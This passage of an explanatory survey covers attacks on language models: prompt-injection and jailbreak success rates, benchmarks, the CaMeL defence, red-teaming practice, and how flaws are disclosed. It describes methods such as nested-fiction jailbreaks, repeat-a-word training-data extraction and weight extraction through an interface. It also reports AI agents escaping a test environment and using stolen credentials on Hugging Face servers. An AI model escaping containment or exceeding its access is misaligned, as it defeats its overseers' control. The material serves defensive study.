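The measured success rate after a hundred attempts is much lower, so some targets must be far more resistant than average. An attacker who can try repeatedly still gets into most targets.

Newer models do better on their developers' tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives figures from August 2026 for three versions of GPT-5.6. One, Sol, failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. Indirect attacks, hidden in a tool's output, succeeded 2.94 to 3.77 per cent of the time. OpenAI describes its later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than Sol.

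A model can apparently get better at resisting injections while getting slightly worse at refusing harmful requests from its own user. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection. But Mythos 5.1 also gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

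All these rates depend on who is attacking. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test the automatic safety check in Claude Code, its programming agent. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the firm ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each and none succeeded. The researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for Claude Code, and it worked roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the time in a small sample.

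Both results can be correct. No successes in 720 runs is good evidence about those 72 scenarios but very little about any others. Rehberger's figure is for one attack that worked, so it doesn't estimate how often attacks in general succeed. A company deciding whether to give an agent access to its files should probably give more weight to Rehberger's result, because an attacker needs only one method that works.

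The results for repeating the user's request vary even more. In *PromptArmor*'s tests, 29.89 per cent of attacks beat this defence. In *CapLite* (2026), 969 of 7,432 attacks (13.04 per cent) beat it across eight small models. Nasr's adaptive attack beat the same kind of defence more than 95 per cent of the time. The tests used different models as well as different attacks, but a buyer who saw only one of these figures would have little idea how safe the defence was.

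The benchmarks also have faults. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives an AgentDojo example in which a user asks an agent to pay a bill, but the injected text has replaced the bill's contents, including the payment details. No agent could complete this task, however well it resisted the attack. The paper also shows that a clumsy defence can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Under attack, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61 per cent of its tasks without a defence and 32 per cent with an injection detector.

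Companies that sell protection also publish benchmarks. In *FrontierBreach*, PromptArmor, a security company that shares its name with the defence above, reports successful attacks on the leading models of every provider it tested, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has a commercial reason to find such attacks, but a successful attack is easier to verify than a claim that none exists.

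### An attacker nobody has agreed on

Rando and colleagues argue that attacks on language models pose problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those researchers studied before. They warn that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress. The easiest way to judge their case is to compare the new problems with the definitions of an attacker that earlier researchers had agreed on.

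| Problem | What the attacker may do | What counts as success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network protocols | Read, block and invent messages, but not break the encryption | Learning a secret or posing as somebody else |
| Encryption | Choose two messages and see one of them encrypted | Guessing which one it was more often than chance allows |
| Image classifiers | Change each pixel by up to ε | A wrong label |
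| Jailbreaks | Write anything at any length, and sometimes retrain the model | A "harmful" answer |
| Prompt injection | Write anything in material that the model reads | An action the user did not authorise |

Jailbreaks have no clear definition of what the attacker may do or what counts as success. Researchers limited how much an attacker could change an image because replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog isn't an interesting attack. But a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the user types, so there's no natural limit on the input. Some inputs still clearly shouldn't count, such as a request to repeat a harmful passage the user supplied, because the model reveals nothing new by repeating it.

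Researchers also have to decide whether each answer is harmful. They usually use another language model as the judge, which is less accurate than a person and may count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success. An attack may fool the judge as well as the target. A defence that used the same judge to block answers would get a perfect score by definition. Nasr's team also found automatic judges unreliable, and checked its successful attacks by hand.

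Results on commercial models are hard to reproduce. When somebody reports a jailbreak, the developer may train the model against it or add a filter, often without announcing the change. This protects users, but the next researcher may test a different system under the same name. Rando and colleagues worry that such secrecy will hide weaknesses, as it has in other areas of security.

Some older problems are also no longer well defined. Researchers used to ask whether a particular record was in a model's training set, which was a yes-or-no question when each record was distinct. A language model may know the plot of a Harry Potter novel from reviews and fan discussions, even if the novel was never in its training set. Similarly, making a model forget a record used to mean producing the model that would have resulted from training without that record. Developers now want models to forget whole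 subjects, such as how to make biological weapons, but still know biology.

Rando and colleagues consider the reply that researchers have stopped studying toy problems and started on the real one, as critics of work on tiny pixel changes had asked. Another reply is that models are already becoming harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of the average attack, but most models still produce harmful text under the worst attacks. They also point out that the simpler image problem remains largely unsolved, so they see little hope for the vaguer problems of language models.

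Their argument is strong for jailbreaks and weaker for prompt injection. They acknowledge that the goal of an injection is often clear and that AgentDojo can measure it exactly. Checking whether an agent sent an e-mail its user didn't ask for doesn't require a theory of harm. They are also pessimistic mostly about making the model itself resist attacks, but a developer can sometimes change the rest of the system so that the model's resistance matters less.

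### The planner that never reads the e-mail

Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, took this approach in 2025 with a design called CaMeL, which splits the agent's work between two language models and puts an ordinary program, the interpreter, between them. The privileged model plans the work and sees only the user's request. The quarantined model reads outside material and can't use tools. *ToolFence* (2026) describes how the interpreter attaches a record of source and permitted uses to each piece of data and carries it along as the data moves from step to step.

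Suppose Leila tells her e-mail assistant to send her signed lease to the address in the letting agent's latest message.

1. The privileged model reads this request and writes a short program, which finds the message, extracts an address, opens the lease and sends it to the address.
2. The interpreter runs the program and finds the message.
3. The quarantined model reads the message and returns an address. The interpreter records that this address came from an outside e-mail.
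4. Before sending the lease, the interpreter checks a policy. In this example, private files may go only to addresses that Leila typed herself or keeps in her contacts. The address is in neither place, so the interpreter stops and asks her.

An attacker might hide an instruction in the message telling the agent to forward Leila's bank statements. An ordinary AI agent could obey it. Here, even if the instruction completely fools the quarantined model, that model can't open or send files, and the program has no step that opens bank statements. The attacker could instead make the quarantined model return the attacker's own address. The policy stops that attack at the fourth step, although it would also interrupt Leila if the letting agent had a genuine new address.

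The interpreter acts much like a reference monitor, because every action has to pass through it, but it can't check whether information is true. If Leila had only asked when the agent was coming, hidden text could make the quarantined model give the wrong time, and no policy about sending files would prevent this.

Two successes in ordinary software, memory-safe languages and parameterised database queries, help explain the design. Both remove a class of mistake instead of correcting individual mistakes. Memory-safe languages such as Java and Rust, for example, prevent the out-of-range writes that C allows, so programmers don't have to remember to check for them.

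Programmers can't simply apply the database fix to a language model, because the model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. David C therefore prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, a program with special privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks language models are "inherently confusable".

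CaMeL makes the distinction outside the model. The letting agent's message can supply a value to a program that the privileged model has already written, but it can't add a step. A parameterised query works in a similar way and has a similar limit. It can keep a visitor's words out of the command, but if the website doesn't check who is asking, a visitor who types someone else's account number can still see that person's account. CaMeL therefore needs policies as well as separation.

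### Fewer attacks and fewer finished tasks

*AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly small model from 2025. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 50.4 per cent of the time in one series of tests and 34.7 per cent in another. CaMeL reduced both rates to 0.3 per cent. But it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking, from 63.2 per cent to 28.1 per cent. The loss was smaller during attacks, because they also disrupt an unprotected agent. Under attack, the agent completed between 40 and 45 per cent of its tasks without a defence and 31 per cent with CaMeL.

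Part of the loss occurs because CaMeL's privileged model has to write its program before the tools return any results, so it needs to know in advance what form those results will take. An ordinary agent can look at a search result and then work out how to use it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that the usual tool descriptions left out the form of the results, and that the agents were reasonably useful only once it was added. The paper describes adding it as a modest job that a developer does once for each set of tools. A better planner would probably also recover some of the lost tasks, since writing a correct program in advance is difficult for a small model.

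Better descriptions won't help with every task. If Leila says "do whatever the letting agent asks", the plan depends on the message, which the design is meant to prevent. CaMeL is also slower. *ToolFence* attributes much of the delay to the programs, which are usually longer than an ordinary agent's choice of tool.

When agents work together, CaMeL can protect each one separately and still leave the messages between them unrestricted. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends the checks to those messages. Cryptographers similarly found that two protocols could each be safe alone but unsafe when run together.

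Research on such defences is growing quickly. *AutoDojo*, *ToolFence*, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* and *CapLite* all appeared between June and November 2026, and all used or extended AgentDojo. This makes their results easier to compare, but also gives designers a reason to build defences that suit one benchmark.

### Harden the model, constrain it, or define the problem

Researchers disagree about where to put most of their effort. Some want to train models to resist attacks. This is the only approach that could work wherever people use the model, including in conversations without tools, where there are no actions to check. It also needn't greatly reduce the number of tasks the model completes for users. The falling attack success rates of 2026 suggest that developers are making progress.

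The objection is that training on known attacks tends to protect only against those attacks. Researchers made image models meaningfully robust only when they searched for new attacks during training, and even then only against the kind of attack they searched for. OpenAI has built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, which learns through self-play to find weaknesses in models. If developers use such attackers throughout training, they may get closer to the method that worked for images. But the attackers would still have to find the kinds of tricks that human experts think of, and in Nasr's tests automated attackers often didn't.

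Other researchers prefer to constrain the system around the model. Limits on what an agent can do still hold after an attacker fools the model, so defenders don't have to anticipate every possible wording of an attack. David C recommends such limits, and also recommends logging failed actions, because an attacker will probably need several attempts. David C adds that anyone who can't tolerate the remaining risk perhaps shouldn't use a language model for the job. Biggio also doubts that researchers can secure models in isolation, except in narrow cases where inputs are simple and attackers have few options.

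Constraints help much less against jailbreaks, because the harmful output is the text itself. Developers can add filters, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.1 but stricter safeguards. Anthropic had found no critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1 when it published the system card, though it says the filters still block some harmless requests about computer security. Filters are usually machine learning models too, so an attacker can try to fool them. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

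Rando and colleagues want more work on defining the problem. They suggest that papers state whether they demonstrate a real danger or study attacks scientifically. A paper about a real danger can be useful even if nobody can define "harmful" precisely. For scientific work, they favour narrow problems with exact rules. For example, researchers might allow an attacker only to add a prefix of fixed length to a request. Two groups could then compare their defences and tell which was better.

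In image research, fixed rules made false claims easy to expose but led to only modest defences. Exact definitions have been more useful where they described something an owner wanted to prevent, as Bell and LaPadula's rules did for military secrets. "No private file goes to an unapproved address" is a rule of this kind, and a program can enforce it. For agents, therefore, the case for constraining the system is the strongest of the three, even though the constraints currently leave some tasks unfinished. Nobody has yet written a comparable rule for what a chatbot may say, so developers who want to prevent jailbreaks still have to rely mainly on training and filters.

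## 2022–2026: Red teaming of language models

Developers get people to provoke bad answers from a chatbot to find out how it can go wrong. They call this red teaming, a name that comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own side and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, RAND ran simulations in which a red team played the Soviet Union. These tested plans rather than machines, since the players were trying to stop a crisis from turning into a nuclear war, according to *For Those Who May Find Themselves on the Red Team* (Shoemaker, 2025).

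The tiger teams of the 1970s did similar work on computers, and the NSA later used red teams to test classified systems. These testers could usually tell when they had succeeded. For example, if a client said that no outsider should be able to read the payroll file, the team could show that it had succeeded by producing a copy.

AI companies kept the term "red teaming" but often used it for testing a model's behaviour. Microsoft has had an AI red team since 2018, but Majumdar and colleagues recall that when ChatGPT appeared in 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had worked in the military or cybersecurity. A year later an American executive order, since revoked, mentioned red teaming eight times. It defined the practice as a structured effort to find flaws. Its examples of flaws included discriminatory outputs and "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", though testers can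 easily disagree about whether an answer is undesirable.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six exercises and 104 research papers and found no agreed scope or test of success. Of the papers, 69 dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that almost everyone would recognise, such as leaking private information. Some papers assumed an attacker who could only type prompts, while others assumed one who could tamper with the training data. Nearly two years later, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) found that AI red teaming still had no coherent theory.

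### Testing a pharmacy's chatbot

Suppose a pharmacy chain is about to release a chatbot that answers questions about medicines and can look up a customer's prescriptions. The steps in this example draw on planning questions from Feffer and colleagues and on *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of Microsoft's team by Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues.

1. The chain and the red team agree on the scope, including the exact version of the model, its system prompt and its filters. They also list what worries them. Here, the chatbot might recommend a dangerous dose or show one customer another's prescriptions. The user needn't be malicious, since a confused customer could get the dangerous dose too.
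2. They settle the team's access. Testers with only the public chat window see what a customer would see. Testers who can switch off the filters will find more weaknesses in the same time, though customers may never meet some of them.
3. The team attacks for two weeks. One tester asks a question outright, another claims to be a nurse, and a third works up to the question over twenty messages. When something works, a program tries hundreds of variations.
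4. The team grades the answers. Anyone can see that the chatbot has shown the wrong person's prescriptions. Only a pharmacist can say whether a dose is dangerous, and two pharmacists may disagree about a borderline one. Somebody also has to decide whether one bad answer in 500 attempts is acceptable.
5. The team reports which attacks worked, how often they worked, and which risks it did not test.
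6. The chain makes repairs, and the team repeats the old attacks and tries new ones.

Microsoft's team calls repeated rounds of attack and repair "break-fix cycles", and the company used them on its Phi-3 models. Retesting matters more for some repairs than others. If the chain changes the software so that the chatbot can open only the logged-in customer's records, a programmer can check that change directly. But if the chain trains the model to be more careful about doses, it has to attack the model again to find out how well the training worked.

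### Experts, crowds and programs

The six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined used three kinds of team:

| Team | Time and access | What it is likely to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invited experts | Six or seven months in two cases, sometimes with the safeguards off | Risks outside the chosen specialists' fields |
| A crowd of paid workers or visitors to an event | About 30 to 50 minutes a task, through the ordinary interface | Risks that take longer to bring out |
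| Other language models | As many prompts as the computing budget allows, usually with full access to the model's weights | Harms that the automatic grader has not learned to recognise |

Anthropic published 38,961 attacks produced by crowd workers so that others could test their own models. People with little time tend to reuse whatever worked, and some of these workers kept attacking the same weak spot instead of looking for new ones.

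Organisers can prevent this by setting tasks. At a Boston cancer centre in November 2024, 42 people in four teams spent two hours trying to make a model reproduce copyrighted material, including passages from novels, according to *Red Teaming for Generative AI, Report on a Copyright-Focused Exercise* (2025). But testers given a list of tasks are unlikely to find problems that aren't on it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues use programs to test more widely but think people remain essential. A language model can judge whether an answer contains hate speech, for example, but is less reliable at assessing answers about medicine or weapons. People are also better at judging how a chatbot should respond to somebody in distress, or what would offend people in another culture.

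### Two summers at DEF CON

The largest crowd exercise took place in August 2023 at the DEF CON hacker conference, with White House support. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* quotes the organisers' report that 2,244 people tested eight models over two and a half days. They held more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics and exchanged over 165,000 messages with the models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The models came from companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic.

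Participants sent in 2,702 submissions, a little more than one each. According to ITPro Today, the main result was that chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules but very easy to lead into false statements. The finding about false statements is the more informative one, because if a visitor can get a false statement in under an hour, so can anyone. A visitor's failure to get a forbidden answer in that time is little evidence that an attacker with a week would fail too.

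The 2024 event was less ambitious and probably a more useful example for later ones. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) describes it as "less flashy and more procedural". Participants all tested one model with Inspect, a British government software tool, and practised reporting flaws. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, by the winner of the prize for the best single submission, explains that participants had to find flaws missing from the model card, the developer's document describing what the model is meant to do.

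The card gave the judges something to check reports against, which the 2023 contest largely lacked. But a developer who promises very little on it leaves testers with little to disprove.

### Success rates that don't compare

Many teams now summarise their work as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that they got a model to answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that two such rates often measure different things. In one study they examined, a new jailbreak method scored 89 per cent and an older one 31 per cent. But the new method had 392 tries at each request, with a program picking out the most promising answer, while the older one had a single try. If a request works only 1 per cent of the time, the chance that it works at least once in 392 tries is

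1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent each harmful request to a small Llama 2 model 50 times without any jailbreak, using a setting that made its answers vary widely. At least one try succeeded for 83 per cent of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, which allowed about 50 tries per request, the best jailbreak succeeded for 88 per cent of requests on this model, and most of the others for less than 60 per cent. The two studies graded answers differently, so their results are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that some elaborate jailbreaks work little better than repeating the request.

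Some of the requests weren't harmful either. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests about political activities and thought that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case.

The automatic judge can also distort a comparison between two models, even if it is equally accurate on both. Suppose two chatbots each give harmful answers to 50 requests out of 100, and the judge grades 80 of each chatbot's answers correctly. On the first chatbot, it misses 12 harmful answers and wrongly flags 8 harmless ones, so it reports an attack success rate of 46 per cent. On the second, it misses 5 and wrongly flags 15, so it reports 60 per cent. A buyer comparing these rates would choose the first chatbot, although both gave the same number of harmful answers.

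These problems affect rates but not individual findings. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red teaming works as an "existence proof". If the pharmacy's chatbot shows a tester someone else's prescriptions even once, the chain knows that it can happen and can justify fixing it without knowing how often it does.

### Complaints about the practice, and a reply

Majumdar and colleagues think AI companies have made red teaming too narrow, reducing it from its original purpose of questioning a whole plan to looking for faults in a finished model. They want red teams to start before anyone builds the system, by asking, for example, whether a pharmacy needs a chatbot at all, and to continue until the company retires it.

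This history fits the war games better than computing, where tiger teams attacked finished systems from the start. A team that questions every decision over a product's life would also be hard to distinguish from competent management. But Majumdar and colleagues are right that many failures come from how a model interacts with users and other software, and testing the model alone will miss them.

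Microsoft's experience is partial evidence against this criticism. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* reports that models made up only 24 per cent of the products in the company's account of 80 operations since 2021. The rest were applications, features, plugins and assistants. In one operation the team found an old kind of flaw with an ordinary fix, an outdated video-processing component that an attacker could use to make Microsoft's server send requests on the attacker's behalf. Microsoft had a large security staff, though, so the criticism may well fit smaller companies better.

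A harsher complaint, made in *Security practices in AI development* (2025), is that red teaming is "security theater", a show of safety that companies put on when the public is worried. The paper also notes that red-team reports follow no common standard. Feffer and colleagues use the same phrase for claims that red teaming can deal with every risk. None of the six exercises they studied led a company to withhold a model, and only three produced public examples of what the testers had found. It was often unclear whether the company had fixed the problems. But the exercises were more than a show, since testers in all six found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

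Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge such scepticism. They reply that a red team's job is to look for new kinds of harm, and that safety scores should come from benchmarks. They also say that testing can't make a system completely safe, and that the realistic aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth. Willis Ware suggested much the same standard for commercial data in 1967. That standard seems reasonable for a pharmacy's chatbot, but it is much less comforting for a model that might help somebody make a biological weapon, because a single success could be catastrophic and the attacker may not care about the cost.

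### From hobby to job

In the 1990s the L0pht's members built careers on their public attacks, and people who attack language models now have some of the same opportunities. There are prizes, and specialist firms such as Gray Swan and Irregular sell testing. *Organization Matters* (2025) interviewed 15 people who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Six worked inside technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked for independent red-teaming firms and two had joined government projects. Their average age was 26. The sample is too small to show how common each kind of job is, but it does show that people were doing this work for a living.

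For a profession to form, employers must also be able to tell experts from beginners. A ten-day contest run in September 2025 by HackerOne, the bug bounty platform, and Hack The Box, a security training company, suggests that they can. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered and 217 took part. About 98 per cent of the active players solved the introductory task, so getting past a simple safeguard is poor evidence of skill. Only about 34 per cent solved the last task, which combined several defences.

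Companies have also hired people who study their weaknesses. Shoemaker points to a 2017 post in which OpenAI researchers explained how hard adversarial examples were to prevent and invited interested readers to "consider joining OpenAI". OpenAI later hired Mikita Balesni, a founding member of the outside evaluator Apollo Research, and Jasmine Wang, who had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute.

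Balesni and Wang, however, came from research organisations rather than the websites where people swap jailbreaks for fun. Researchers have collected and tested jailbreaks from such sites, so hobbyists' work reaches professionals even when the hobbyists aren't hired. A jailbreak also earns its author a less lasting reputation than L0phtCrack did, because it may stop working before a prospective employer tries it.

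People who red team language models may spend their days reading abusive text, which network testers seldom have to do. Majumdar and colleagues warn that this can harm testers psychologically.

### Who pays, who publishes and who sets the scope

Feffer and colleagues point out that a company's own red team may never recommend cancelling a release, because of conflicting interests, while outsiders may recommend cancellation but can't enforce it. They cite a survey of people at leading AI laboratories in which 98 per cent agreed that laboratories should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models. But a laboratory that commissions a test usually pays for it, decides what the team may attack and has a say in what the team publishes.

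Public events don't entirely avoid this. The report on the 2023 DEF CON contest had authors from Cohere and Google, whose models were among the eight tested, and the organisers sent it to their corporate and government partners for review before publication. The authors said they had done the analysis independently. That may well be true, but it would have been easier to believe if none of them had worked for a company in the contest. A company's employees can still be critical, though. Chouldechova and colleagues, all at Microsoft, criticised common practice in their own industry.

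*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* argues for public programmes that use outside testers, and says that many people support the idea but few have tried it. Outside testers would still need a company's cooperation to examine anything they can't see from the chat window.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026, which followed a real break-in rather than a red-team exercise, showed how delicate such cooperation can be. In July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,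 promised independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.

About three weeks later OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Wang and a third safety employee, Tomek Korbak. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, quotes the company's statement that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. It later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

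The three replied in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in individual posts. Korbak said he was told, though not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. Wang said that OpenAI had cited her access to an executive's e-mail. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep advanced models possible to monitor. He said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and he believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also denied leaking information about a new model to the press.

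Outsiders can't settle this. OpenAI has not said which rules the three broke, and the three are defending their own conduct. A company can have good reasons to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and the reasons may not have been the same for all three. But the letter says OpenAI was still writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. If so, its staff had to guess how much they could tell METR.

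An outside evaluator depends on employees to explain how the company's systems work and where to look. Employees who think they could be fired for a misjudged message will probably say less, even if OpenAI was right about these three. The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise on access for evaluators and to set clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would also protect OpenAI, because it could then name the rule an employee had broken. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company says it has not abandoned its safety commitment.

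## 2023–2026: Reporting flaws in language models

People outside AI companies also find flaws in chatbots, and they have to decide whom to warn and how long to wait before publishing. At first they used the 90-day deadline that Project Zero had popularized for ordinary software.

### Ninety days for ChatGPT

In July 2023 a team that included Nasr, Carlini and Tramèr discovered that ChatGPT would sometimes output its training data if a user asked it to repeat one word forever. After many repetitions the model began to produce other text, some of it copied word for word from the web, including people's contact details. The team spent about $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 passages. The team reported the flaw to OpenAI on 30 August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* 90 days later, on 28 November.

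Within days of publication, users who tried the request reported a warning that they might be breaking OpenAI's terms of use. The warning dealt with the exploit but not the vulnerability, which was that the model had memorised the passages. The researchers drew this distinction themselves. To remove the memorised text, OpenAI would have had to train another model, which would probably have memorised something too.

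Carlini and others published a second case in March 2024, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. In its last step, a language model multiplies a short list of internal numbers by a large table of weights to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. In a toy model with two internal numbers and four tokens, if two answers have the scores (3, 1, 4, 5) and (1, 2, 3, 0), every other list of scores the model can produce is a mixture of those two, such as their sum, (4, 3, 7, 5). An attacker collects lists until new ones are only mixtures of old ones. The number of lists needed to make all the others shows how many internal numbers there are, and the attacker can then reconstruct the table, apart from an unknown choice of coordinates.

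OpenAI didn't give customers the full list of scores, but its programming interface showed the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let customers raise the score of any token. The researchers combined these two features to work out the remaining scores. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the last layer of two of its smaller models for under $20, then deleted what they had recovered. By the time the paper appeared, OpenAI and Google had changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

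This was much closer to an ordinary repair, because the interface is conventional software. It runs on the company's own computers, so customers had nothing to install. An embargo was useful because the companies could use the time to make changes. In the ChatGPT case, 90 days was enough time to block one request, but the model still contained the training data it had memorized.

The custom spread anyway. *ACL 2025 Tutorial LLM Guardrails Security LLMSec* (2025) says that a wait of 30 to 90 days is common and that Association for Computational Linguistics conferences have required disclosure since April 2025.

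### Flaws that come and go

The router flaw that the invented researcher Nadia reported was easy to handle because her program reproduced it every time, one manufacturer was responsible, and an update removed it. A flaw in a chatbot may have none of these features.

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a certain question 1.5 per cent of the time. If the developer's staff try the question 20 times, the chance that they see nothing wrong is

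0.985²⁰ ≈ 74%

If a language model gives a harmful answer to a prompt only about 1.5 per cent of the time, the developer may well fail to reproduce the problem and close the report. After a repair, the developer would need about 200 harmless answers in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the rate had fallen at all. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, therefore recommend that finders report how often the bad output appears, as well as how to produce it.

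The finder also has no numbered version to check. With the unannounced changes described earlier, users avoid the patch gap, but the finder can't be sure that the next model will keep the repair. A developer that has published a model's weights can't correct the copies people have already downloaded.

Many models also share flaws, so whoever finds one may have to tell several vendors. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two techniques that worked on several companies' chatbots with almost the same wording. One, called Inception, placed one fictional scenario inside another and affected eight services. CERT published on 25 April 2025, 50 days after telling OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek, 38 days after telling Meta and 17 days after telling X.

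CERT reported that vendors had altered their services to prevent the jailbreaks. But the only vendor statement in its note came from DeepSeek, which called the matter "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not an architectural vulnerability. CERT said it had received no statement from the other six companies.

The repair may not have lasted. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relays the account of a researcher who had worked with CERT staff and reported two jailbreaks to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". The researcher said that the same Inception prompts still worked on Claude shortly before the company's stock market flotation, and that Anthropic had not answered messages about it. This is one person's second-hand account, and it doesn't show whether the repair never worked or stopped working in a later model. If the flaw had been in a router, Nadia could have found out by testing each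 version.

### Vulnerabilities and abuse

The software procedure also assumes that the finder and the vendor agree that something is broken. In August 2019 Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, told the USENIX Security Symposium that most of the harm people suffer from technology doesn't come from broken software. According to Goerzen and Coleman, he showed a triangle with a small tip labelled "InfoSec", for information security, and a large base labelled "Abuse", which he defined as "the technically correct use of the products we build, to cause harm". For example, a stalker can use a social network to find a former partner without breaking into any system.

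Many worries about chatbots belong in the base of Stamos's triangle. When a chatbot flatters a user who is losing touch with reality, for example, there is no attacker and no unauthorized access. A jailbreak is harder to place because the user gets around a restriction, as in a break-in, but the result is text the model could already write.

AI companies' own rules mostly follow Stamos's line. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, collected the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They found that 96 vendors had no channel for reporting flaws and that only 48 mentioned AI risks in their policies. Where policies did deal with AI, they accepted some kinds of report much more often than others:

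| Subject of the report | How often in scope |
| --- | --- |
| Breach of a traditional security goal | 91% |
| Model extraction | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Hallucination | 17% |

Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into 46 that clarified which AI reports they wanted, 115 that had a policy but did not mention AI, and 103 "restrictive" ones. The "restrictive" group mostly reflects the 96 vendors that had no reporting channel at all, rather than companies that had considered AI reports and refused them.

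Piao and colleagues also looked at 320 publicly recorded incidents involving these vendors and found that most concerned the content a system produced. So the vendors were most willing to receive reports about the kinds of problems that appeared least often in the public record. But that record is biased, because journalists and users notice an offensive answer more easily than covert data theft.

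### Bounties with a confidentiality agreement

Some companies pay for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced rewards for universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of subjects. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists the top payment as $25,000. It also reports that Google's programme accepted prompt attacks and training-data extraction but excluded jailbreaks, and that Meta's covered only privacy and security. In a later Anthropic round, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, participants attacked filters that the company had not yet deployed. Testing filters before deployment avoids much of the disclosure problem, because no users depend on them yet.

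*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) criticizes the terms on which developers accept jailbreak reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave both work in AI safety research and have found jailbreaks in leading models. According to them, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had a definite route for reporting jailbreaks in August 2026. To report a jailbreak that concerned chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, a researcher had to apply, be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covered even flaws the company had already resolved, and Anthropic graded each report against criteria the researcher couldn't see.

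Unlike ordinary embargoes, these agreements had no end date, so developers lost their main reason to fix flaws quickly. It was also unclear whether a researcher could warn a second developer whose model had the same flaw.

At other companies, researchers often had nobody to report a flaw to. Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to xAI's safety address in October 2025, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Google argued that a disclosure programme is the wrong way to handle such problems, because repairing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both could be true of different jailbreaks. But even if a repair takes years, a company can use a report to watch for the technique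 and suspend the accounts that use it.

### Protection first, then a form

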